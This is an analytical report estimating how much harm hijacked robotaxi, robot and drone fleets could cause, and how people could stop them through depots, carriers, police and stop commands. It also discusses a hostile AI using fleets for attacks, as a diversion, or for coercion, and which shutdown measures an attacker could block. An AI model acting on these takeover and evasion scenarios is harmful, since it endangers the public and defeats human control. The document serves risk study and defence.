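Amazon alone has more than a million warehouse robots, far more than all the humanoids sold so far. Most are drive units, and one carrying a full shelf can weigh more than half a tonne. They move in areas that only technicians normally enter, so a hijacker could make them crash into each other or block the aisles but could hit few people. Amazon's technicians wear vests in these areas that signal nearby units to slow down or stop.

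Fire may be a greater danger than collisions. In July 2021, three robots collided at a London warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado and started a fire, and the company had to evacuate the building.

Industrial arms are fixed in place. When somebody opens the gate in the fence or presses an emergency stop, a circuit separate from the main software cuts the power to the motors, and mechanical brakes hold the arm. Some arms slow down under control first, and the circuit cuts the power soon afterwards. A drive unit carries its own battery, so a site-wide stop has to reach it by radio. Drive units are typically built to halt if they lose the signal. Whether a hostile update could change that depends on how separate the stopping circuit is from the main software.

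These protections are becoming less universal. Since 2022 Amazon has used a wheeled robot called Proteus that moves among its staff without a fence. Boston Dynamics advertises "fenceless guarding" for Atlas, which means that sensors are supposed to detect people so that no physical barrier is needed. An emergency stop also works less well on a humanoid, because a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. A standards group is writing separate safety rules, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance.

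### What would make robots more dangerous

In a home, unlike in a warehouse, a hijacked robot would be close to people who are unprepared and sometimes asleep. The American company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. With the owner's permission, company staff can steer NEO remotely for tasks it cannot yet do. An intruder in the remote-control system might be able to command the robot's motion without changing any software.

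Robot vacuums show how one flaw could affect many homes. The access credentials of one Shark vacuum worked on others in the same region of its cloud service. The researcher who found this tested it only on two vacuums he had bought, but in 24 hours he saw about 674,000 machines that seemed to have the remote-command feature, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The maker fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026. If the machines had been humanoids, the same flaw could have left hundreds of thousands of families living with a robot that an attacker could command.

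More capable hands would make humanoids more dangerous than stronger legs would, because a robot that can cook has to handle knives, hot oil and a stove, and could then injure people in ways that its own weight and speed do not allow. Atlas can already lift 20 kilograms with one hand, but that does not show how well it would handle a knife. Most humanoids now run for only a few hours on a battery, but Atlas can swap its own in three minutes.

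Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas has learned a skill, the customer's entire fleet can use it. Agility Robotics, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, links its robots through a cloud platform (Sacra's *Agility Robotics*). If many robots rely on one model on a central server, whoever controls the model could change what they all do without sending them an update.

Weak motors would be the most reliable protection in a home, because no software can make a motor stronger than its hardware allows. They would also make the robot less useful, since helping an adult out of bed takes enough strength to hurt one.

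## Charging, maintenance, networks and shutdown

Most civilian machines need a person within a day to charge them, refuel them or free them when they get stuck. Without that help, a hijacked robotaxi could operate for about ten hours at most in city traffic, a humanoid robot for two to four hours, and a drone for less than one hour. Crashes and traffic jams would stop many robotaxis much sooner, so a reasonable middle estimate for a robotaxi is about two hours.

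### How long each machine runs

The running times below are rounded, typical values for a full battery or tank.

| Machine | Running time | What a person does | What is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 10 hours in a city, 4 on a freeway | Plugs it in, cleans it, frees it | Driving to the depot; charging only in trials |
| Private electric car | 14 hours in a city, 4 on a freeway | Plugs it in | Almost nothing |
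| Petrol car | 20 hours in a city, 7 on a freeway | Refuels it | Nothing |
| Camera drone | 20 to 45 minutes | Changes the battery | Charging, if it has a docking station |
| Delivery drone | Under an hour | Loads it, often charges it | Charging at some sites |
| Crop-spraying drone | About 10 minutes with a full tank | Fills the tank, changes the battery | The flight |
| Humanoid robot | 2 to 4 hours | Charges it, lifts it if it cannot get up | Battery changes on Atlas |
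| Warehouse drive unit | About an hour between short charges | Frees it when it jams | Charging |

The robotaxi figure is based on the Jaguar that makes up much of Waymo's fleet. Its battery holds about 85 usable kilowatt-hours. At an average of 15 miles an hour, the motor uses about 5 kilowatts. If the computers, sensors and heating use another 3, the car draws 8 kilowatts in total, and a full battery lasts between 10 and 11 hours. Few cars have a full battery at any given moment, so the average car would run for much less time.

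A robotaxi's battery would run flat before dirt stopped the car, because the main sensors have small wipers and sprays. Robotaxis get stuck more often. In Hubbard's figures for California, each Waymo car drove at most about 170 miles a day and needed remote help slightly less than once a day.

### Inside a robotaxi depot

Waymo's cars drive themselves back to depots. About 70 people work at each one, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. Handlers charge and park the cars, collect their data and fix technical problems, while other staff clean them. In *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, Herger (2026) counted about 200 cars at one depot at 2:30 p.m., up to a sixth of Waymo's cars in the San Francisco area.

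Those cars would be the easiest to stop, because staff could leave them unplugged or park a truck across the exit.

Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) reports that a company needs four to six such sites in a medium-sized market. Brett Hauser, who runs the charging company Voltera, says each needs 4 to 12 megawatts. Voltera's own ten sites have 40 megawatts in total, an average of 4 each. AV Fleet Tech's *Uber just quantified what an AV depot actually costs* reports that a depot Uber plans in Houston will have 40 fast chargers and just over 4 megawatts, or about 100 kilowatts per charger. At that rate a charge takes roughly an hour, so the site could charge 200 cars in about five hours.

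Some Waymo cars also use public fast chargers. InsideEVs' *Waymo's Public Fast-Charging Problem Is Infuriating EV Drivers* reports that the company has people at some of these sites to help the cars. Closing the depots would therefore not stop all charging, but a person would still have to connect the cable.

Robots may soon take over the job of plugging in robotaxis. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) describes a robotic arm from Rocsys that can plug in and unplug up to ten of them. The arm was in a pilot in April 2026, and Rocsys planned a large rollout for 2027. In a depot with such arms, staff would have to switch off the power to stop the charging, instead of just not plugging in the cars. This is easy if there is a physical switch that the depot's software cannot override.

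Away from the depot, Waymo relies on roadside crews and contractors. Jacobs's *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* describes how tow-truck drivers get jobs through an app to close a door that a passenger left open or collect a car with a flat battery. One towing company in Los Angeles said its crews can spend from ten minutes to an hour looking for the car. If 100 crews each needed half an hour per car, removing 3,000 cars would take 15 hours, and most of the batteries would be flat before then.

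A Waymo car with a flat battery can't drive, whatever software it runs. An open door also stops the car, but only because its software requires the doors to be closed, and hostile software might not have that requirement.

Before an attack, a hostile AI that controlled the dispatch system could keep sending people to charge its cars and free stuck ones, since the jobs would look normal. After the first deaths, workers would probably refuse these jobs. Waymo has hired an outside company, Element, to manage charging, energy and maintenance, according to Electrek. Element's staff might be able to stop the charging even if Waymo had lost control of its servers.

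### The strandings of 4 July 2026

On the evening of 4 July 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of battery in a traffic jam in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The bridge was closed to traffic, and the crowds who had watched fireworks from it were all trying to leave at once.

Reports differ on how many Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco on July 4. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens, though a witness it interviewed had seen about 20. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, puts the number at around a dozen, and Waymo said only that congestion had disrupted "several" vehicles. These counts may all be honest, because videos show stopped cars in more than one part of the Presidio and nobody seems to have counted them all. Only some of the cars ran out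 of power; Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, says "several" did.

Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars, and tow trucks removed others. At one junction, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled car instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers behind them took a while to realise they had to overtake.

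The batteries were probably low before the jam began, because drivers described being stuck for about two hours. A stationary car using 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and heating would take 28 hours to empty a full battery, but less than three hours to use up the last tenth. In an attack, a robotaxi caught in a jam could therefore stay switched on for a long time, but could do little harm while other cars boxed it in.

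Many people in the area also lost phone service. Philip Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. The strandings are good evidence that a fleet can run out of both power and human help in one evening, but weaker evidence about hijacked cars, which might drive over a kerb or push through a gap that an ordinary robotaxi would avoid.

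### When the connection fails

Machines respond to a lost connection in different ways. Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan probably stopped because they had lost their connection. Waymo's cars carry their driving software on board and can continue without a link until they need remote assistance. A camera drone normally flies back to its starting point, and a warehouse drive unit typically halts. A private car is hardly affected, because its driver does not need the network.

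These responses are software, so a hostile update could replace the instruction to stop with an instruction to continue. The new code would run on the car's own computer and use its cameras and stored map. Satellite navigation would also keep working, since the car only receives those signals.

Cutting the network connection would stop an intruder who sends each command from a server, but not code that is already installed. Even then, the attacker could no longer send new targets or coordinate the cars. Robots that depend on a model on a central server could no longer plan, though they might finish a movement they had started.

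### Ways to stop a fleet

People could try to end an attack in at least six ways. The speeds are rough estimates except where the text cites a real case.

| Measure | Speed | Cost to the public | Could the attacker block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator orders all cars to stop | Minutes after the decision | Blocked streets | Yes, from the servers or the cars' software |
| Operator revokes stolen accounts and keys | Minutes to days | Owners may lose their apps | Partly, by using other accounts; installed code is unaffected |
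| Mobile carriers block the fleet | About an hour, if prepared | Small for one fleet, severe for a whole network | Not easily; installed code is unaffected |
| Staff stop charging or cut depot power | Hours | Small | Hardly, while people plug the cars in |
| Police and road barriers | Minutes at one place, many hours across a city | Closed roads | No, but cars may take other routes |
| Occupants brake | Seconds | None | Hard with a physical brake, easy with a software button |

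A stop command is the best first measure because it is quick and does little harm. Most of the delay would probably come before anyone decides to send it, as in the San Francisco blackout. The command can only reach the cars if it is sent before the operator or a carrier cuts the connection.

Revoking an account takes minutes once somebody knows which account the intruder is using. But noticing an intrusion can take weeks, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Revoking a signing key prevents further hostile updates only if the cars receive notice that the key is no longer valid.

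Mobile carriers can block traffic to a fleet without the operator's servers, as Sprint did for the Jeeps in 2015, which makes them a useful independent defence. They can do this without affecting other customers. Shutting down a city's whole mobile network would do far more harm, because people could not call an ambulance or receive a warning, and it would be hard to justify when the fleet might keep operating without it.

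Police have sometimes stopped single cars, such as the Waymo car that tried to pass a freeway roadblock in November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block it with their cruisers, and that the patrol had no contact with the company about the incident. If each car took three cruisers, stopping the more than 1,000 Waymo cars in Los Angeles at once would take over 3,000 cruisers. The car at the roadblock was also programmed to avoid collisions. Concrete barriers and steel posts work better than cruisers against a car without that programming, but they protect a street or a square and do not stop the fleet.

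Emergency crews can sometimes drive a stranded robotaxi away. Blasting News (2026) reports at least six cases in which police or firefighters moved a Waymo car. In one, an officer drove the car off a highway about 30 minutes after the call for help. This worked because the cars had stopped and their software handed over the controls. A person could not safely climb into a moving car, and hostile software might not hand over the controls.

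A vehicle's occupants can respond to a hijacking faster than anyone else. In most private cars, a driver who notices something wrong can brake within seconds, so a hijacked car with a person at the wheel would usually stay active for a minute or less. About half of Waymo's moving cars have no one in them who could intervene.

### Emergency instructions to robotaxis

California has the most detailed rules on emergency instructions to robotaxis. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main duties:

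- The company must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area closed to robotaxis, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Emergency crews must have access to a manual override.
- The department can restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or operation in bad weather.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, three days before the strandings in the Presidio.

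California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the two-minute rule as a deadline for issuing a direction to the fleet. How long the cars then take to leave depends on traffic. SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026) reports instead that cars must clear the area in two minutes, which would be impossible in a jam.

California will also fine robotaxi companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

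All these rules assume that the company controls its cars. If an attacker took over its servers, the company could answer the phone within 30 seconds and still be unable to move any of them. Only the manual override might help, provided the main software can't block it.

The regulator's own orders are much slower. California banned Waymo from its freeways five days after the later of the two incidents that prompted the ban, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. That is quick for a regulator but far too slow to affect an attack that lasts hours.

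### How long an attack would last

Suppose a hostile update reaches a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, and the operator's stop command does not work. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- A quarter of the cars are in depots, where staff keep them from leaving.
- The other 3,000 start the attack at the same time.
- Their batteries have between 2 and 10 hours of city driving left, spread evenly, and nobody recharges them.
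- In every hour, a third of the cars still moving crash, get stuck or meet a barrier.

| Hours after the start | Cars still active |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | About 1,330 |
| 4 | About 440 |
| 6 | About 130 |
| 8 | About 30 |
| 10 | 0 |

Half of the cars have stopped after an hour and 42 minutes, and the average car is active for 2.1 hours. Almost none stop because of a drained battery in the first two hours, but any car still running will run out of charge by the tenth hour.

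The last assumption has the least evidence. The average would be 4.3 hours if only a tenth of the moving cars dropped out each hour, and 0.9 hours if two thirds did. With no crashes or jams, battery life alone would limit the average to 6 hours. A stop command that worked after one hour would reduce the average in the original case to 0.8 hours. Two hours is therefore a fair middle value, with a plausible range of one to six.

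The danger would fall faster than the number of active cars, because people would go indoors once they heard what was happening. A car that drove for six hours would probably hit most of its victims in the first few minutes. The earlier figure of 0.05 deaths per hijacked car already covers the car's whole drive, so multiplying it by the number of hours would overcount the deaths.

Other machines could run no longer than the times in the first table. A drone attack would last less than an hour unless someone changed the batteries or the drones had powered docking stations. Most humanoids would stop within four hours, and many would fall over much earlier.

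A stopped car may still be dangerous, because hostile software could start it again if its battery has charge. Somebody would have to disconnect it or reinstall its software before it went back on the road.

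## How much damage a hijacked fleet could do in total

If a hostile AI could drive today's largest robotaxi fleet into people, it would kill about 90 in a middle estimate, fewer than die on American roads on an average day. The range is zero to about 2,000 deaths. Hijacking a future manufacturer's millions of driverless cars would be much more dangerous, with more than 10,000 deaths in the middle estimate. Stopping vehicles could kill more people than ramming, but only if it paralysed many large cities or halted trucks for days.

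### The formula

The expected number of deaths is the product of four factors:

deaths = machines in the fleet × share reached × share driven at people × deaths per machine

- **Machines in the fleet** are all those that take software or commands from the same company.
- **The share reached** is the part of the fleet that gets the hostile software or command before somebody discovers it.
- **The share driven at people** is the part of the reached machines that the attacker can set in motion before a shutdown. It excludes cars that staff keep in a depot and cars that obey the operator's order to stop.
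- **Deaths per machine** is the average over all the machines that the attacker drives. The estimate from vehicle-ramming attacks is 0.05, with a range from 0.003 to 0.7. It already allows for emergency braking and empty streets, so the third factor must not count them again.

The formula gives the toll of an attack, counting only people outside the vehicles. It doesn't give the probability of an attack.

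### Three fleets

Waymo has about 4,000 robotaxis and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The third case is a hypothetical carmaker whose software can drive three million privately owned cars with no one on board. The closest real fleet is Tesla's cars with Full Self-Driving, but they normally have a driver.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 10% | 90% | 100% |
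| Share driven at people, robotaxis | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Share driven at people, private cars | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Deaths per machine, robotaxis | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Deaths per machine, private cars | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

All the shares are estimates based on judgement. The 10% share of vehicles reached assumes that engineers find the malicious update at the second stage of a rollout, and the 90% share is roughly what a well-hidden update reached in the staged-rollout example. For robotaxis, the middle value of 50% assumes that a quarter of the cars are in depots and that the operator stops a third of the rest in time. The shares for private cars are lower because most are parked, many in closed garages, and some have an owner inside who can brake.

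| Fleet | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 robotaxis | 0.1 deaths | 90 | 2,100 |
| 20,000 robotaxis | 0.6 | 450 | 10,500 |
| 3 million private cars | 9 | 13,500 | 300,000 |

The middle result for the largest fleet equals about four months of American road deaths. The high result of 300,000 deaths is probably too high even as an upper limit, because it requires 1.5 million cars to hit two people each. Many of those cars would be stuck behind wrecks, and people would already be going indoors. The table therefore uses 0.2 deaths per car for this result instead of 0.7, which would give more than a million deaths. The formula treats every car as equally dangerous, which becomes less accurate as the number of cars grows.

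The estimated death toll for humanoid robots is much smaller. If hostile software reached 90% of the roughly 13,000 robots that AgiBot shipped in nine months, a tenth of those were switched on, and these killed an average of one person per 1,000 robots, about one person would die.

### Which factor matters most

The next table starts from the middle case for 4,000 robotaxis, 90 deaths, and changes one factor at a time.

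| Factor changed | Deaths at its low value | Deaths at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 10 | 100 |
| Share driven at people | 18 | 135 |
| Deaths per machine | 5 | 1,260 |

The number of deaths per machine has by far the largest effect on the total, but the weakest evidence. This number depends largely on whether a car will brake for a pedestrian when its main software commands it not to. If the attack took place, an independent safety controller would therefore save more lives than a slower rollout. When comparing companies, however, fleet size matters even more, since the imaginary maker has 750 times as many cars as Waymo.

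The factors also tend to be high or low together. An attacker who can hide a malicious function from a company's reviewers probably knows the software well enough to disable emergency braking and the stop command, while an unskilled attacker would probably fail at all three.

The range of possible tolls depends on whether the three shares and rates vary together. If each is equally likely to take its low, middle or high value, independently of the others, the fleet of 4,000 kills more than 1,000 people in 15% of cases and fewer than one person in 11%. If they always move together, each of these outcomes has a 33% chance. The average toll also rises from about 300 to about 730, although the average of each factor stays the same.

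The computer security writer Bruce Schneier uses the term "class break" for a flaw that opens every copy of a system at once. In *Class Breaks*, he points out that people still picture car crime as individual thieves stealing individual cars. *Terrorists Could Use Teslas to Kill Us* (2018), a security consultant's essay in the Washington Examiner, applies the idea to insurance. Insurers can predict ordinary crashes because one driver's crash hardly affects another's, but a single flaw could cause thousands of claims on the same day. Records of past crashes are therefore almost no help in pricing a fleet attack.

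### Earlier estimates of deaths

The best-known published estimate is about 3,000 deaths, close to the toll of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It comes from *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report that the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog wrote with anonymous car-industry engineers. Unlike most warnings, the report includes the calculation behind its estimate.

It imagines malicious software that spreads unnoticed through a maker's cars and then disables the brakes and airbags at rush hour:

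1. The software infects 80% of the vulnerable cars.
2. About 7% of American cars are on the road at the busiest time.
3. Of the infected cars on the road, 80% crash.
4. One person dies for every 200 crashes, as in ordinary traffic.

Multiplying these (0.8 × 0.07 × 0.8 ÷ 200) gives about one death per 4,500 vulnerable cars. Three million cars, roughly one year's sales of a large maker, would then cause about 670 deaths. Consumer Watchdog reaches 3,000 by raising the rate to one death per 1,000 cars, on the grounds that the attacker would be trying to kill and ambulances could not cope. More than three quarters of the total therefore comes from this increase, a judgement that the report does not back with a calculation.

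The assumption that 80% of the cars crash is also doubtful. A driver whose brake pedal fails can still let the motor slow the car, use the parking brake or steer clear, and many cars move slowly at rush hour. If only 20% crashed, the calculated total would be about 170 deaths, or 750 with the same upward adjustment. But the estimate covers only one model year, and a flaw that affected several years' cars would put several times as many people at risk.

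The result is still useful because it describes a different attack from ramming. The victims are mostly people in the cars, and the attacker doesn't need to steer or see the road. If 3,000 people died, that would be about 0.018 deaths per infected car on the road, which is between the low and middle values for a car driven at pedestrians. Two quite different methods therefore give similar rates, though both depend heavily on guesses.

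Consumer Watchdog was campaigning for a roughly 50-cent switch that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet. The switch would not stop the attack in the group's own example, because the malicious software would already be in the car. The group says the switch would be most useful afterwards, when owners could disconnect their cars and start driving again.

Justin Cappos, the New York University professor who helped design the Uptane update standard, made a far higher claim. He told The Times in 2017 that any nation able to launch a cyber-strike "could kill millions of civilians by hacking cars", according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue hackers and hostile states could 'kill millions' using hijacked cars* (2017). The article gives no calculation for the figure. Rob Wainwright, then the director of the European police agency Europol, called such comments "sensationalist".

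At 0.05 deaths per car, an attacker would have to drive 40 million cars at people to kill two million. Britain had about nine million connected cars at the time, from many makers, and hardly any of them could drive themselves. So Cappos's claim is not credible for direct deaths, although he was right that a country's cars could become a national security problem.

### Stalled cars in Manhattan

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulates traffic in which a random selection of hacked cars stops at the same moment. The other drivers go around them where they can.

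According to the study, a road closes suddenly once stalled cars happen to stand side by side across all its lanes. This blockage depends only on where the stalled cars are, unlike ordinary congestion, which builds up slowly. It is an example of percolation, the physics of when scattered pieces join into an unbroken barrier.

Their formula starts with two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes. If they are less than 14 metres apart along the road, measured between their centres, no other car can get between them. On a road of length L, the chance of this is q = (14/L) × (2 − 14/L), with L in metres. If there are n stalled cars in each of ℓ lanes, the chance that the road is blocked is

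P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

On one kilometre of two-lane road, the chance q that a given pair of stalled cars, one in each lane, blocks the road is about 2.8%. Six stalled cars in each lane make 36 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is 64%. On a three-lane road, six in each lane make 216 combinations of three cars, but each is much less likely to block the road, so the chance falls to 15%. The formula closely matched the simulations and also worked on recorded positions of real cars on American roads.

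Vivek and colleagues then took a street map of Manhattan and marked each street as open or blocked at random, using these probabilities. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the open streets split into separate pieces, and people could no longer drive across the island. Below about 2,500 stalled cars in total, more than 95% of the streets stayed connected. But in one simulation, 2,500 stalled cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

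The four largest makers each made about a tenth of the cars registered in New York State. In the model, if all of one maker's cars stopped at rush hour, there would be a more than 40% chance that Manhattan's streets would split into disconnected parts. With two makers, the chance is over 95%. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), the university's announcement of the study, adds that stalling a tenth of all cars at rush hour would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

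These results were about the future when the researchers published them, and their announcement opens with a scene set in 2026. Only about 20% of American cars were connected at the time, by Consumer Watchdog's count, so no maker could have stopped a tenth of the cars in New York. New cars have since made the model more realistic. But stealing an owner's account would not be enough for this attack, because the attacker would have to change software that can stop a moving car.

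Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, says that the model ignores traffic spilling from blocked streets into others, which would make matters worse, and that cities without a regular grid, such as Boston or Los Angeles, might suffer more. The model also leaves out how people would respond. Drivers can push some stalled cars aside, and police can send ambulances along pavements or the wrong way up a street. The model describes the first minutes well but cannot show how long the paralysis would last. The study does not estimate how likely such an attack is, and ordinary accidents have never come close to testing the model in New York, where there are at most about 30 on the roads at any one time.

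Today's robotaxi fleets are too small to cut off whole districts of a city. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, spread over a larger area than Manhattan, where even 2,500 stopped cars would leave most of the borough connected. During the blackout of December 2025, stopped cars blocked particular streets but not the whole city. A fleet of 20,000 with 5,000 cars in one dense city might be able to cut off whole districts.

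Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing a city's connected cars among 20 separate networks, so that a breach of one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking the city into disconnected areas. This would help against an intruder in one network, but much less against a malicious update, which the maker would send to its cars on every network.

### Deaths from stopped vehicles

Stopped cars can kill people in three ways: by causing crashes, by holding up ambulances, and by cutting off supplies.

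Crashes are probably the smallest danger in a city. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulated nine self-driving cars in one lane. Attacks that made a car speed up caused rear-end collisions, while attacks that slowed one down only delayed the cars behind it, by up to 11 seconds. But the simulated cars reacted instantly, which human drivers cannot do, and in Wuhan drivers ran into the back of stopped robotaxis. If many cars stopped suddenly on a fast road, people could die within seconds.

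The effect on ambulances is easier to estimate because cities sometimes close their roads for marathons. Anupam Jena and colleagues compared older Americans who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest on the day of a local marathon with similar patients on other days. They reported in 2017 that 28.2% of the marathon-day patients died within a month, against 24.9% of the others. Ambulance journeys on marathon mornings took about four minutes longer.

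Gridlock would delay ambulances much longer than a marathon does. Suppose that in each million residents, 30 people urgently need an ambulance each day, and the delays kill three of them who would otherwise have lived. (Both numbers are guesses.) To match the 90 direct deaths in the middle case for Waymo's fleet, gridlock would have to affect 30 million people for one day, or ten million for three days. Gridlock would also reduce ordinary crashes, but at the American rate of road deaths this would save only about ten lives a day among 30 million people.

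Supplies matter more if the stoppage lasts. The American Trucking Associations, an industry lobby, has argued that hospitals would start running short of basic supplies within about a day of a national truck stoppage, and that food shortages would become serious within about three. The lobby has an interest in making trucks look indispensable, but the British fuel protests of September 2000 support part of its argument. Protesters blocked fuel depots for about a week. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, hospitals postponed operations, and some supermarkets rationed food. The country recovered soon after the protests ended, and there was no wave of deaths.

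Consumer Watchdog warns of a much longer interruption, because checking hundreds of millions of connected cars after an attack could take months, during which the country could not move food properly. This seems too pessimistic for an attack on one maker. Three million cars are about 1% of American vehicles, and food travels mostly in trucks, which other companies make. The fear would be much better justified if most truck makers had bought the same flawed component from one supplier.

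Indirect deaths could therefore exceed direct ones in two situations. In the first, the attacker can stop the machines but not drive them, so nearly all the harm is indirect. This is closer to what an attacker could do with most connected cars today. In the second, the attack disables vehicles that a country cannot replace for a week or more. This second danger grows as people come to depend on automated trucks, warehouses and deliveries, even if each machine becomes safer.

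### Local disaster or strategic threat

Military planners call a threat strategic if it can affect a whole country's defence, as nuclear weapons can. Some writers apply the word to mass hacking, often citing Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The Washington Examiner's *Driverless Cars Could Become WMDs* reports that Tait ended a 2018 conference speech with a picture of a mushroom cloud.

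Tait's own example was a hijacked Windows update that could wipe out supply chains or the power grid. The article's writer extended the argument to self-driving cars. *Strategic Keynote* (Aitel, 2018), a summary of the speech, doesn't mention cars. According to the summary, Tait argued that automatic updates protect computers from known flaws but are themselves a strategic risk, and he cited the 2017 NotPetya attack as evidence.

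The argument carries over to cars in one respect. An attacker who has found a flaw can hijack each additional car at almost no extra cost, whereas a missile destroys only one target. The 2018 essay in the Washington Examiner argued that there was still time to act, because an agency like America's NSA could carry out such an attack but the Islamic State and North Korea could not. That reassurance is weaker now that AI agents have broken into a real company's network.

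The way companies recovered from the NotPetya cyberattack supports the view that a hijacked fleet would cause only local disasters. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers in ten days, while staff worked by hand. Its chairman said cargo volume fell by only about 20%. Cars are harder to repair than office computers, but most people can manage without any one make of car. Even Consumer Watchdog expects an attack to affect only one make, since the makers' systems differ and no maker has 20% of the American market.

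Experts think attackers are more likely to target the systems around robotaxis than to hijack whole vehicles remotely, according to *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026). The only expert the article names, Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which sells software to carmakers, also says that AI lets attackers find and exploit flaws far faster. The experts' prediction about targets fits what criminals and pranksters have done so far, but those attackers had nothing to gain from killing people, so it is a poor guide to what a hostile AI would do.

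In the article that Consumer Watchdog reposted, Nidhi Kalra of the RAND Corporation says the benefits of autonomous vehicles "vastly outweigh" the risk of misuse. If such vehicles prevented a tenth of American road deaths, they would save about 4,000 lives a year, more than the high estimate of deaths from a hijacking of today's largest fleet. This is a strong argument for having robotaxis, and fitting them with independent brakes would keep most of the benefit while removing much of the risk.

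On these figures, a hijacked fleet today would cause a local disaster, or several at once. Millions of self-driving cars running one company's software would be a strategic threat, since the middle estimate of 13,500 deaths is more than four times the toll of the 11 September attacks.

As a remedy, the essay in the Washington Examiner proposes that every autonomous machine carry a separate safety controller that would also obey a government order to shut the machine down. This would make ramming much harder, but anyone who stole the government's keys could stop every machine in the country. A controller that takes no outside commands would avoid this danger, though the government couldn't use it to shut down a fleet.

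### Civilian machines in scenarios of AI catastrophe

Writers on AI catastrophe have paid little attention to hijacked civilian fleets. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentions hacking into weapon systems as one way an AI might take power, but suspects this would be slower than building its own machines. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems kill almost everybody with biological weapons and use drones only against the few survivors.

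As a main weapon against humanity, hijacked civilian vehicles would be much weaker than a pandemic. Even 300,000 deaths would be fewer than one American in a thousand, and most of the machines would stop within hours because nobody would recharge them. The attack would also alert every government to the AI's existence. The vehicles could become a stronger weapon if robots came to run the power stations, depots and repair shops without human help.

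A fleet might be more useful to a hostile AI as a diversion. Hundreds of crashes would keep police, hospitals and security staff busy while the AI did something else. But companies and governments would start searching their networks, so an AI that relied on staying hidden could lose more than it gained.

The AI might also threaten to crash or stop a fleet unless people obeyed it. Unlike the targets of a nuclear missile, the people threatened would have physical access to the weapon, and could unplug the cars or park them behind a locked gate. The threat would work only if people depended on the vehicles too heavily to do without them. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a related danger, that society could come to rely on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Few cities today would suffer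 badly from a week without robotaxis, but in a country where automated trucks delivered most of the food, switching them off would itself do much of the harm that the AI was threatening.
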